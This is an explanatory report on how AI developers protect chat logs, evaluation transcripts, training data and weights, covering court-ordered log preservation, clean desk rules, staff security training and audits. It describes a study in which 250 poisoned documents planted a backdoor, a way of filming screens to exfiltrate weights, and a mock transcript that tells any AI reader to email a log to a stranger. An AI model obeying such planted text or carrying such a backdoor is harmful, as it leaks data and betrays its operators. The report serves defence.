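A court order can prevent a developer from keeping its promise to delete users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought related claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all future conversations, including those that users deleted, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*.

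The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most use of OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company moved the preserved data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The obligation to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI said it was still holding limited data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

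OpenAI's separate system was a good design. If the company had simply switched off deletion, everyone who could read ordinary logs could still have read chats that users believed they had erased. Other developers should create a separate store and a separate role before they receive an order to preserve logs, so that researchers and reviewers lose access to a record on its normal deletion date even if lawyers have to keep it.

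The next dispute was over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion, but the eventual sample was 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search that sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. In her view, de-identification and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, were adequate safeguards. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* disagrees, arguing that anonymisation can't be relied on to keep chats private. The AOL case supports that criticism, though AOL released its users' searches publicly, while OpenAI's conversations were going to a limited group under court supervision.

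District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company complied, with access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. It also says Wang had relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, and argues that this set no precedent.

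Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Redaction has to remove enough to protect users without making the conversations useless for the purpose that justified opening them. Evaluators face the same trade-off, but usually no judge checks whether they have removed too much.

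In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations for internal use before the lawsuit began (Sizov, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November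 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the main copyright claims could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, it shows the risk of keeping research copies. A de-identified dataset can remain for years after the original chats are deleted and become evidence in a case that nobody foresaw, but staff tend to think they no longer need to manage it. A developer needs an inventory of such copies to delete them on time and to tell a court accurately what exists.

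### Evaluation logs need separate rules

A developer should usually delete ordinary chats quickly, but it has to keep evaluation logs long enough for someone to check the decisions based on them. If it releases a model because the model passed a safety test, the test transcripts are the evidence for that decision. It makes sense to keep them at least as long as the model is in service, in storage where staff can add entries but can't edit or remove them.

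Test questions need protection as well as the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question test, and 50 of the questions leak into its training data. If it memorises those 50 answers and still solves 60% of the rest, its score rises to 64% without any improvement in ability. The leak could cause a false alarm in a test of dangerous knowledge. More seriously, it could make an unsafe model look safe in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

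Access to test questions can damage trust even if nobody misuses them. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems. Outsiders still had to trust that OpenAI had not trained on the problems it could see. With a written agreement and a record of which staff had opened the problems, they would have had evidence to check.

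Evaluators can also put a "canary string", a long random code that appears nowhere else, in each test file. Data engineers can then search for the code and remove any file that contains it before training. This won't catch a question that someone has copied without the code, for instance into a notebook or a chat message.

Transcripts can contaminate training too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up odd behaviour because its training data included published transcripts of an experiment on deceptive models. Evaluation logs should therefore stay out of the general pool of text available to data engineers unless someone approves their use.

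Transcripts of hazardous tests, such as those on chemical weapons, may need tighter limits than any ordinary chat. Sensible rules for these transcripts include:

- The developer grants access to named individuals, not to all evaluators.
- They read the transcripts on managed machines that block copying and exporting.
- Everyone else receives the score and a description that omits the technical steps.
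- A specialist checks any excerpt before it goes to another team or an outside assessor.

These strict rules should apply to every transcript from a hazardous test until a specialist has classified it by what the model wrote. The specialist can then release the harmless transcripts to the wider safety team. Many contain only refusals, wrong answers or textbook chemistry, and keeping those restricted would be excessive and make it harder for colleagues to notice a badly designed test.

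### Protecting training data from changes

Training data needs protection from poisoning as well as theft. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. One employee could easily add that many. Training on far more clean text didn't protect the larger models. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and subtler sabotage may be harder.

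DSP-23, the AICM's control on data integrity, requires providers to validate training data regularly, keep versions of each dataset and prevent unauthorised changes. In practice, an engineer who wants to add documents proposes a change, a second person approves it, and software creates a new version without altering the old one. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data. Before training begins, the software computes the hash again and blocks the run if it doesn't match the approved one.

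A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the data since its approval, and a reviewer can easily approve poisoned data. Suppose an engineer proposes a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the reviewer reads a random thousand. The sample has about a 22% chance of containing a poisoned document, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

Provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it, help when the reviewer misses something. Under DSP-20, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that these records cover each source and every later transformation. If a developer discovers that a labelling contractor has been writing malicious examples, it can use the records to find everything the contractor wrote and every model trained on it. Without them, the developer might have to discard the whole dataset.

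Versioning conflicts with deletion. If the nurse's conversation is in version 14 of a dataset and she is entitled to have it erased, the developer can't keep that version intact. It can create version 15 without the conversation, delete version 14, and keep only the old version's hash and a note of what was removed and why. The developer can then no longer reproduce the original training run exactly, which is a reason to remove personal conversations before they enter a dataset.

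## What does a clean desk policy protect in AI work?

Access controls apply when someone opens a file. Once its contents are on a screen, a whiteboard or a sheet of paper, anyone in the room can read them without logging in, and no system records that they did. A clean desk policy therefore forbids staff from leaving confidential material visible in an unattended workspace.

Control HRS-03 of the AICM requires an organisation to approve, communicate and apply a clean desk policy, and to review it at least once a year. For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance lists training data, model artifacts, prompts and outputs as examples of what must not be visible. It also asks auditors to look for means of enforcement, such as screen locks and workspace monitoring. It's better to point monitoring cameras at doors and walkways, because a camera with a view of a researcher's screen records whatever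 the researcher is reading.

### Advice borrowed from cloud companies

The AICM contains no advice written for model providers on how to carry out HRS-03. The Cloud Security Alliance gives them only one sentence, "The implementation guidelines provided by the CSP apply", where CSP means cloud service provider. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* contain the same sentence. The sentence almost certainly refers to a companion document, *AICMv1.0.3 Implementation Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026). Read literally, it could also mean the instructions a developer gets from its own cloud supplier, which has no say over the whiteboards in the developer's office.

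In its audit guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance expects cloud companies to keep customer configurations, access credentials, logs and billing information out of sight, and to enforce this with screen locks and timeouts on their administrative tools. The older cloud matrix also includes checks that the company has marked out which work areas are secure and that people can see how confidential a piece of data is at the point where they use it. In a 2025 article on the cloud matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance also recommended locking documents away, clearing whiteboards and locking screens automatically.

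The audit guidance for model providers leaves out credentials, marked areas and visible labels, and an AI developer should add all three. Labels are especially useful because an output log looks like any other text. A reviewer who glances at a colleague's screen can't tell a made-up example from a real user's medical question unless the viewing tool displays the classification.

### The ISO rule also covers storage media

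Many companies are certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Its control 7.7, reproduced in AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.7.7*, calls for "Clear desk rules for papers and removable storage media" and clear screen rules for equipment that processes information. The organisation must also enforce these rules appropriately.

HRS-03 covers only openly visible data. Suppose an infrastructure engineer leaves a portable drive with a two-terabyte checkpoint on her desk overnight. She has arguably complied with HRS-03, because nobody can read the weights by looking at the drive, but a cleaner could pocket it. Under the ISO control she should have locked it away, so a developer that still allows such drives should copy the ISO wording into its own policy.

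The ISO control also covers whiteboards and printed output, according to UpGuard, a security vendor. ISMS.online's *Clear desk and clear screen* explains that ISO's 2025 privacy standard has a similar control for papers and media containing personal data. A printed chat log would therefore fall under both. For cloud services, a code of practice reprinted in ITU's *Cloud computing* refers readers to ISO's general guidance. None of these rules was written specifically for AI developers, so each developer has to work out the details itself.

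### What someone can take by sight

A screen with 60 lines of 80 characters shows about 5 kilobytes of text. That makes it possible to estimate how many photographs a snooper would need:

| Material | Assumed size | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Under 100 bytes | 1 |
| Short description of a training technique | 500 bytes | 1 |
| One user's conversation | 5 kilobytes | 1 |
| Test set of 500 questions | 250 kilobytes | 50 |
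| 50,000 lines of code | 4 megabytes | 800 |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 200 million |

Copying the weights by photograph would take about 28 years at one photograph a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and hardly anyone displays weights as text. A clean desk policy therefore does almost nothing to protect weights directly, and most of its value lies in the first few rows.

The 28-year figure assumes ordinary text. A thief who can already open the weight files could write a program to display them as black and white squares, and film the screen. With 16 pixels for each bit, a 4K screen holds about 65 kilobytes. A camera that read 30 such screens a second without errors would capture a terabyte in six days. This would be hard to do unnoticed, but a clean desk rule wouldn't prevent it, because the thief would be at the desk during the filming. The relevant defence is to keep cameras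 out of rooms where people can read the weights, as RAND recommends.

A photographed credential can give someone access to other items in the table. Risk Ledger, which assesses suppliers' security, notes that information that helps someone gain access can be particularly valuable to a snooper. If a password is enough to log in to a storage server, one photograph of it could be as useful to a thief as 200 million photographs of the weights. Hardware keys reduce this risk for staff logins. API keys need more attention, because many work for anyone who has them, and engineers often have them open in a terminal or a configuration file.

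### Applying the rule in an AI office

Automatic screen locks are the easiest part of a clean desk policy to enforce, but how well they protect a screen depends on the delay. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Clear desk and screen control procedure* tells staff to lock their screens whenever they leave, and says that idle screens lock automatically after 30 minutes. If an engineer forgets to lock her screen and leaves for 15 minutes, a 30-minute lock never triggers and the screen is exposed the whole time, while a two-minute lock would limit the exposure to two minutes.

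An unlocked computer exposes much more than the text on its screen. If an engineer is logged in to an AI agent that works with her permissions, a passer-by can type one question and photograph the answer. Any access log would record the request under the engineer's name. To limit the damage when a screen lock fails, a developer can require staff to touch a hardware key each time an agent is about to open anything sensitive.

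Researchers may resist locking their laptops because they leave notebooks and training jobs running for hours. If locking the laptop puts it to sleep and kills the job, some will find a way to keep it awake. Running the job on a server lets it continue while the laptop is locked. The notebook should also hide its results when the researcher unlocks the laptop, or users' conversations may appear on screen in a meeting.

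The rule is harder to apply to wall-mounted dashboards, since they are meant to be visible even when nobody is working nearby. A display of a training run may show the model's code name, the number of chips in use and how quickly its errors are falling, and a competitor could learn a good deal about the next release from these details. A green or red light is enough to show passing staff whether the run is healthy. The details can stay on the screens of people assigned to the project.

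Whiteboards matter more at an AI developer than in most offices because researchers use them to work out methods. A State of North Carolina (2025) procedure requires staff to erase whiteboards that contain information at the end of the day or shift, and to check printers for unclaimed documents. Researchers who don't want to lose their work will photograph the board first, and a personal phone may then upload the picture to a private account. The company should provide an approved way to save what is on the board. Printouts are easier to handle, since few people need evaluation logs on paper. A developer can disable printing for hazardous transcripts, which also prevents office printers from keeping copies of them, a risk that Plerion's *CSA CCM HRS-03* raises.

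Some exposures fall outside HRS-03 because someone is present. In a video call, a researcher who shares her whole screen may show a message from another project, so she should share a single window. If the call has an automatic note-taker, the message also ends up in a recording or transcript, which more people may be able to access than the original. Phones can photograph a screen, and they can also expose messages if previews appear while they are locked. Privacy filters darken a screen when viewed from the side, so they help on a train but not against someone directly behind the user.

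Empty meeting rooms need to be checked for papers, writing left on whiteboards and screens still connected to a laptop. This check could miss a hidden recorder like the one found at OpenAI, because HRS-03 concerns what people can see. Rooms used for sensitive research need a separate search for hidden devices.

### Home offices

HRS-04 requires policies to protect information that staff access, process or store while working away from the organisation's premises. For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends hosting training and experiments in secure cloud environments, encrypting connections, and restricting or banning local storage of sensitive datasets. Auditors check that providers restrict and closely monitor remote connections to high-value research environments. For cloud companies, the Cloud Security Alliance adds that staff should connect only from secured, company-managed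 devices.

These measures keep files off the laptop, which limits what a burglar gets by stealing it, but they don't stop a flatmate from reading the screen over someone's shoulder. Manchester Metropolitan's procedure covers this risk by applying the office rules at home and reminding staff that others may be able to see their screens. Plerion, a cloud security company, suggests that a clean desk policy may be less relevant to fully remote organisations. That seems wrong for a contractor who reads users' conversations at a kitchen table, since the people around her haven't signed a confidentiality agreement.

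A developer can't inspect hundreds of homes as it would an office, and doing so by webcam would invade the privacy of everyone living there. It makes more sense to decide which tasks people may do remotely. Rating ordinary answers at home is probably acceptable if the tool hides personal details and locks quickly. Evaluators should read transcripts of chemical weapons tests only in a marked area of the office.

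### Studies of snooping and compliance

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the best-known experiments on visual snooping. 3M paid for them, and it benefits if snooping looks easy because it sells privacy filters. In the 2015 experiment, a researcher posed as a temporary worker at eight US companies. In full view of staff, he looked for information on desks and screens, took a stack of papers marked confidential, and photographed a screen with his phone. He obtained something in 88% of 43 trials, and in 70% of cases no employee stopped him.

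A larger version in 2016 covered 157 trials at 46 companies in eight countries, and the snoopers succeeded in 91% of the trials. They collected about four items per trial, and about one of them was sensitive, such as a login or a confidential document. Companies with clean desk rules, training, shredding and a way to report suspicious behaviour lost about a quarter less. The design can't separate the effect of clean desks from that of the other measures.

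The headline figures are less alarming than they look because a single staff contact list counted as a success, the companies had agreed to take part, and the experiments didn't measure how often real intruders try this. The most useful finding is that few employees intervened. HRS-03 applies to unattended workspaces, on the assumption that people protect the material in front of them, but employees in these offices mostly didn't.

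Academic research without a filter manufacturer behind it suggests milder motives. In 2017 Eiband and colleagues surveyed 174 people about shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen without permission. Most incidents involved strangers glancing at phones out of curiosity or boredom, often on public transport. The survey covered only incidents that people noticed and were willing to admit to, so it is weak evidence about spies. In an experiment the same year, Aviv and colleagues had 1,173 people watch videos of someone unlocking a phone. After one viewing, about 11% of attempts to reproduce a six-digit PIN succeeded, compared with 64% for a six-point swipe pattern. A quick look can therefore be enough to steal a credential, though the risk depends heavily on the type of credential.

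There is less evidence on whether staff follow clean desk rules. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies in 2008 and concluded that people have a limited "compliance budget", meaning they put up with some inconvenience for security, then start ignoring rules or working around them. This plausibly explains why staff prop doors open, but the researchers didn't measure how many desks were clear. No study of snooping or clean desk compliance at an AI developer appears to be public.

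### Is the rule a ritual?

A sceptic could fairly describe HRS-03 as a rule for paper offices that AI companies follow because it is on a checklist. In the well-known leaks from AI developers, staff uploaded files, posted links or shared copies, and none of the leaks began with someone reading an unattended desk or screen. Supporters also tend to oversell the rule. The SANS Institute's *Clean Desk Policy* template (2014) calls it "one of the top strategies" for reducing the risk of breaches, which is hard to believe when it is compared with access controls and encryption.

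The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *HRS-03* shows the same inflation, matching the cloud version of the control to 11 attack techniques. For eight of them, it cites protection from multi-factor authentication, which the control's text doesn't mention. For the other three, which involve screen capture and copying to physical media such as USB drives, it cites automatic locking and logout. Locking hinders a passer-by at someone else's computer, but not an authorised employee using their own computer.

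The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because reading a whiteboard leaves no log, and a competitor who learned a training method this way would look much like one who had discovered it independently. The rule also guards against people whom other controls handle badly, such as visitors, cleaners, and colleagues from other projects who can enter the building but aren't allowed to open the files. If a company divides its methods into compartments, as RAND suggests, a whiteboard in a shared corridor can still reveal one compartment's methods to staff outside it.

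Where to require each measure depends largely on how much staff time it takes. If 1,000 employees each unlock their screens six extra times a day, at five seconds a time, the company loses about eight hours of work, or one person's day. Spending two minutes each on clearing desks every evening would take 33 hours, or about four people's days. Automatic locks take little enough time to require everywhere. Clearing desks and banning phones make more sense in marked areas where people handle research methods, users' conversations or hazardous transcripts. Applying those rules to the whole building would try staff's patience over desks that hold nothing confidential.

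## Does security training change how staff handle sensitive material?

Clean desk rules, like rules about notebooks and local copies, work only if staff know and follow them. Training can teach staff the rules, but it is much less certain to change what they do. Two of the largest field experiments tested whether trained employees fell for fake emails less often than untrained ones. In one they did, but only slightly, and in the other they fell for them more often. Very few studies have tested whether training changes how staff handle sensitive files.

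### What the AICM asks training to cover

Under HRS-11, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a model provider's general awareness programme covers data poisoning, attacks on models and the protection of intellectual property. A standard course on passwords and suspicious emails would leave these topics out.

HRS-12 covers staff with sensitive access. Suggested training topics for them include prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it, and model inversion, in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The content should also differ by role. In the Cloud Security Alliance's examples, staff who deploy software learn to do it securely, while researchers study anonymisation and the ethical use of models.

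HRS-14 covers competence in AI itself. The Cloud Security Alliance advises providers to compare the skills staff have with the skills they need, define levels of proficiency, and test progress with quizzes. Even at a company full of AI researchers, a security engineer who used to defend a bank may not know how closely to guard a late checkpoint. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, similarly says that managing AI artifacts takes different expertise from traditional cybersecurity. A researcher who can explain backdoors, in turn, may not know how to revoke an API key. NIST's draft security profile for AI also calls for training on AI systems' capabilities, limits and threats, according to the National Law Review.

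### Curricula for three roles

*Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020), a literature review, distinguishes rules, knowledge and skills. "Encrypt emails" is a rule, recognising which information is confidential takes knowledge, and using the encryption software is a skill. A quiz can test rules and knowledge, but testing a skill takes a practical task. The three courses below are invented examples.

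An infrastructure engineer learns where weights may be stored, which actions need a second approver, how to check a file's signature, and how to hand over a service account. For her test, she moves a dummy model to a new cluster in a copy of the real system. The file's signature doesn't match, and a message that seems to come from her manager asks her to skip the second approval because the launch is tonight. She passes if she stops, reports both the mismatch and the message, and leaves no extra copies of the model behind.

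In training, a researcher learns what he may tell outsiders, why removing names may not make a conversation anonymous, which files a coding agent may open, and how notebooks save the text they display. He is then asked to prepare a notebook for sharing. The examiner has planted the names of 20 invented users in the notebook's saved results, and afterwards searches the file and its version history for them. Many people would clear the results but forget that the repository keeps earlier versions.

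A model evaluator learns to classify transcripts, protect test questions, and recognise text in a log that could hijack an AI tool. She then sorts 20 mock transcripts and summarises them for another team. One includes a patient's name, one is marked as containing hazardous instructions, and one contains an instruction for any AI model reading it to email the log to a stranger. She should remove the patient's name, restrict the hazardous transcript, and keep the one with the email instruction away from any AI assistant that can send messages.

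Practical tests give better evidence of competence than interviews. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that auditors ask evaluators how they handle sensitive output logs, but people can accurately describe a rule they regularly break. Even a practical test shows only what someone does while being tested, so developers should also check a sample of real notebooks and exports.

### Making training a condition of access

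The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on employment agreements, HRS-07, is firmer about timing than HRS-12. It tells providers to make training on AI risks and compliance a prerequisite for system access, and to verify completion through automated onboarding. A developer can use the same mechanism for role-specific courses:

1. The training system records who passed each course, which version they took, and when.
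2. The access map states which course each role requires.
3. When someone requests a file, the access system checks both records. It refuses if the person has no pass, or if the pass is more than a year old or for a version that the company has withdrawn.
4. The system reminds people a month before their pass expires, and again a week before.

The developer also has to plan for emergencies. If an engineer's pass expires at midnight during an outage, a colleague with a valid pass could authorise a few hours of access, which the system would log. Another company may hold contractors' training records, so the simplest solution is for the developer to run the course itself.

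Making a course mandatory doesn't ensure that everyone takes it on time. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, requires its employees to complete security training every year, but an average of 16.3% were overdue during a study in 2023. At that rate, a developer with 500 privileged staff would have about 80 people with overdue training. Automatically blocking their access until they complete the course would solve this problem, but it wouldn't ensure that they pay attention to it.

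### Two large experiments with fake emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or about the email they had clicked on. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

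The trained groups clicked on phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email made a much larger difference. A request to reset an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a notice about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static page showed no such improvement. However, interactive sessions took more effort to finish and fewer people finished them,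 so those who did may have been more careful than those who finished a static page.

The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the mandatory annual course and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the rest because there was no untrained group to compare them with, so a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same result as a useless one. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies people's quiz scores fell back to their old level within four to five months.

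*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study from ETH Zurich, found that training did harm. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company received eight fake phishing emails. A randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they fell for one, but didn't have to read it. That half took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a small survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

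A short warning at the top of the email worked much better than the training, cutting clicks by 64%. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake phishing emails, so every warning was correct. Real filters make mistakes, and people who see false alarms every day may stop reading the warnings.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024) found a small benefit from training. But employees who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than what the training taught.

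### Why other studies find larger effects

Reviews of the research look more encouraging. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found an overall effect of 0.75 standard deviations. The effect was 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behaviour, but 0.36 on behaviour itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people on the precursors and about 64% on behaviour.

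The estimate for behaviour is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.09 to 0.80, includes both no benefit and a large one, so Prümmer and colleagues go too far in concluding that it shows "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". No training method was significantly better than the others, according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

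Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measured. Most of the 69 studies tested precursors of behaviour, such as knowledge, and some of those that examined behaviour itself relied on self-reports. Participants also gave the training different amounts of attention. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, whereas most sessions at UC San Diego Health lasted under a minute.

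Many workplace studies lack a control group. If a company sends staff a simulated phishing email about holidays in January and one requesting passwords in June, its click rate might fall from 31% to 2% because the second email is less convincing, even if staff learned nothing.

Comparing employees who saw a training page with those who didn't can make the training look more harmful than it is, because only people who click on a fake email see the page. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake email campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance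 of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Better pages, such as ones that urge people to report suspicious emails, could largely eliminate this increase.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. But organisations that invest in training may well invest in other defences too.

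### Evidence on handling data

Clicking on a phishing email resembles careless data handling in that people make a quick decision while concentrating on something else. But phishing relies on deception, and a researcher can save users' conversations in a notebook without being tricked into it. The employees differ too, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of specialised IT workers.

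None of these experiments covers deliberate theft. Linwei Ding probably knew that he was breaking Google's rules, so another training course is unlikely to have stopped him.

The study closest to the work of reading output logs was done in a hospital. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without permission. That night, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had noticed and that such access violated privacy. Four of them did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no email.

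This effect is very large, but it comes from a warning email rather than a course. The email told people that someone was watching, which may have mattered more than any reminder of the rule. Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as before, so the warning mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. The study can't show whether a warning would prevent a first offence. The paper also calls the study nonrandomised, although it says the hospital chose the recipients at random. One of its authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

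Still, an AI developer could easily copy the idea. If a reviewer opens a conversation outside their assigned sample, the system can send them a request for an explanation the same day. This requires access logs and someone to act on them, so it can supplement monitoring but not replace it.

Evidence on role-specific training is thinner. In the *Clinical Simulation Program for the Training of Health Profession Residents*, trainee health workers practised situations involving patient confidentiality. Their attitudes to sharing images changed, and some said they had deleted photos afterwards. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on training staff to handle model weights or AI output logs.

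A large developer could run a randomized trial, assigning researchers to take the notebook course either now or in six months, then checking one notebook from each person for saved conversations. If 10% of untrained researchers' notebooks contained saved conversations, and the course halved that, the company would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller developers would have to pool their results. The company should also report how many people left or dropped out, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends for phishing experiments, because the people who skip a course may be the ones who handle data carelessly.

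### How much should a developer rely on training?

Ho and colleagues argue that an organisation with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical measures than on training. They suggest hardware keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, because these can protect people who have already clicked a phishing link. The same reasoning applies to AI artifacts, since a notebook that clears its outputs when saved protects users' conversations even if the researcher has forgotten the training.

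The case for training is that technical controls leave many decisions to people. Software can't reliably judge whether a researcher may describe an unpublished result at a conference, or whether a colleague's questions about another project are suspicious. Staff can't follow rules on such matters if nobody has told them the rules. Training also makes discipline fairer. OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired disagree about whether its policies were clear. A dated record of what a company taught its staff would help settle such a dispute.

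The evidence is weak for another benefit that supporters expect from training, that people will report their mistakes. Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a fake email and seeing the training page raised later reporting by less than one percentage point. In the ETH Zurich study, only 6% of people who fell for a fake email and saw no training page reported it immediately, probably because most never realised what had happened.

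Feedback was more promising in that study. Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who heard nothing. Reports also came quickly enough to be useful, with 30% to 40% arriving within half an hour. A developer could similarly give staff a simple way to report misplaced files and tell them what happened as a result.

In its guidance for US federal agencies, NIST (2024) advises that cybersecurity and privacy learning programmes should encourage behaviour change and lead to a culture of privacy and security. It also suggests metrics for improving these programmes. According to MeriTalk, an earlier draft included practical exercises and role-based training alongside general awareness campaigns. Changing behaviour is a better aim than just getting staff to complete training, though the experiments show that it is hard to achieve.

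To find out whether its own training programme works, a developer has to measure what staff do. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) proposes counting incidents in which staff send sensitive data to private email addresses or fail to wipe old devices properly. An AI developer could also count conversations saved in notebooks and log exports outside an assigned project. These counts can rise even while behaviour improves, because better monitoring can detect more incidents.

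The case for technical limits is stronger than the case for training wherever a limit is practical, particularly for weights. Training is still worth having for the decisions left to staff, and it takes fairly little time. An hour a year for 1,000 employees adds up to about 125 working days. But a developer shouldn't loosen an access rule because everyone has passed a course. It should also promise not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. An evaluator may learn from the course whom to call about a misplaced log, but she may not call if she expects to lose her job.

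## How do auditors check access maps, training and clean desks?

Auditors check whether staff follow a developer's policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) gives steps for both the developer's own auditors and outside firms. Passing a course or opening a weight file leaves a dated record, so an auditor can check both by comparing records. A transcript on an unattended desk usually leaves no record, so someone has to inspect the desks in person.

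### Asking, observing, inspecting and repeating

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, ranks four ways of gathering evidence. In PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, the order from weakest to strongest is asking, observing, inspecting records and repeating the procedure. The ranking works just as well for access to weights. Take a rule that nobody may open production weights without having passed a course in the past year:

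- **Asking:** the auditor asks the infrastructure manager whether her engineers follow the rule.
- **Observing:** the auditor watches an engineer request access and sees the system look up his training record.
- **Inspecting records:** the auditor reads the course certificates and access grants of particular engineers and compares the dates.
- **Repeating the procedure:** the auditor works out from the raw records whom the system should have refused, then compares the answer with what it did.

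A manager who is asked whether a control works may give an honest but wrong answer, and the PCAOB does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that it works. Observation covers only a few minutes, and everyone knows the auditor is there.

Auditors also assess a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people follow it, and it operates effectively if they did follow it throughout the audit period. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) adds a test between the two for whether the organisation has implemented the control at all.

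One GAO audit found failures of both design and operation. In early 2025 the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes most federal payments, gave a member of the Treasury's Department of Government Efficiency team access to three payment systems. The employee resigned six days later without completing the required security training. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), officials said the employee hadn't needed to, because bureau policy allowed 60 days. The policy was badly designed because the bureau could follow it and still let untrained people see payment data.

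Treasury policy also required users to sign the security rules before getting access. This control was well designed but failed in operation. Officials gave the employee access without a signature because they assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed. GAO assessed 14 controls, five of them on access. The bureau fully implemented five of the 14, but none of the access controls.

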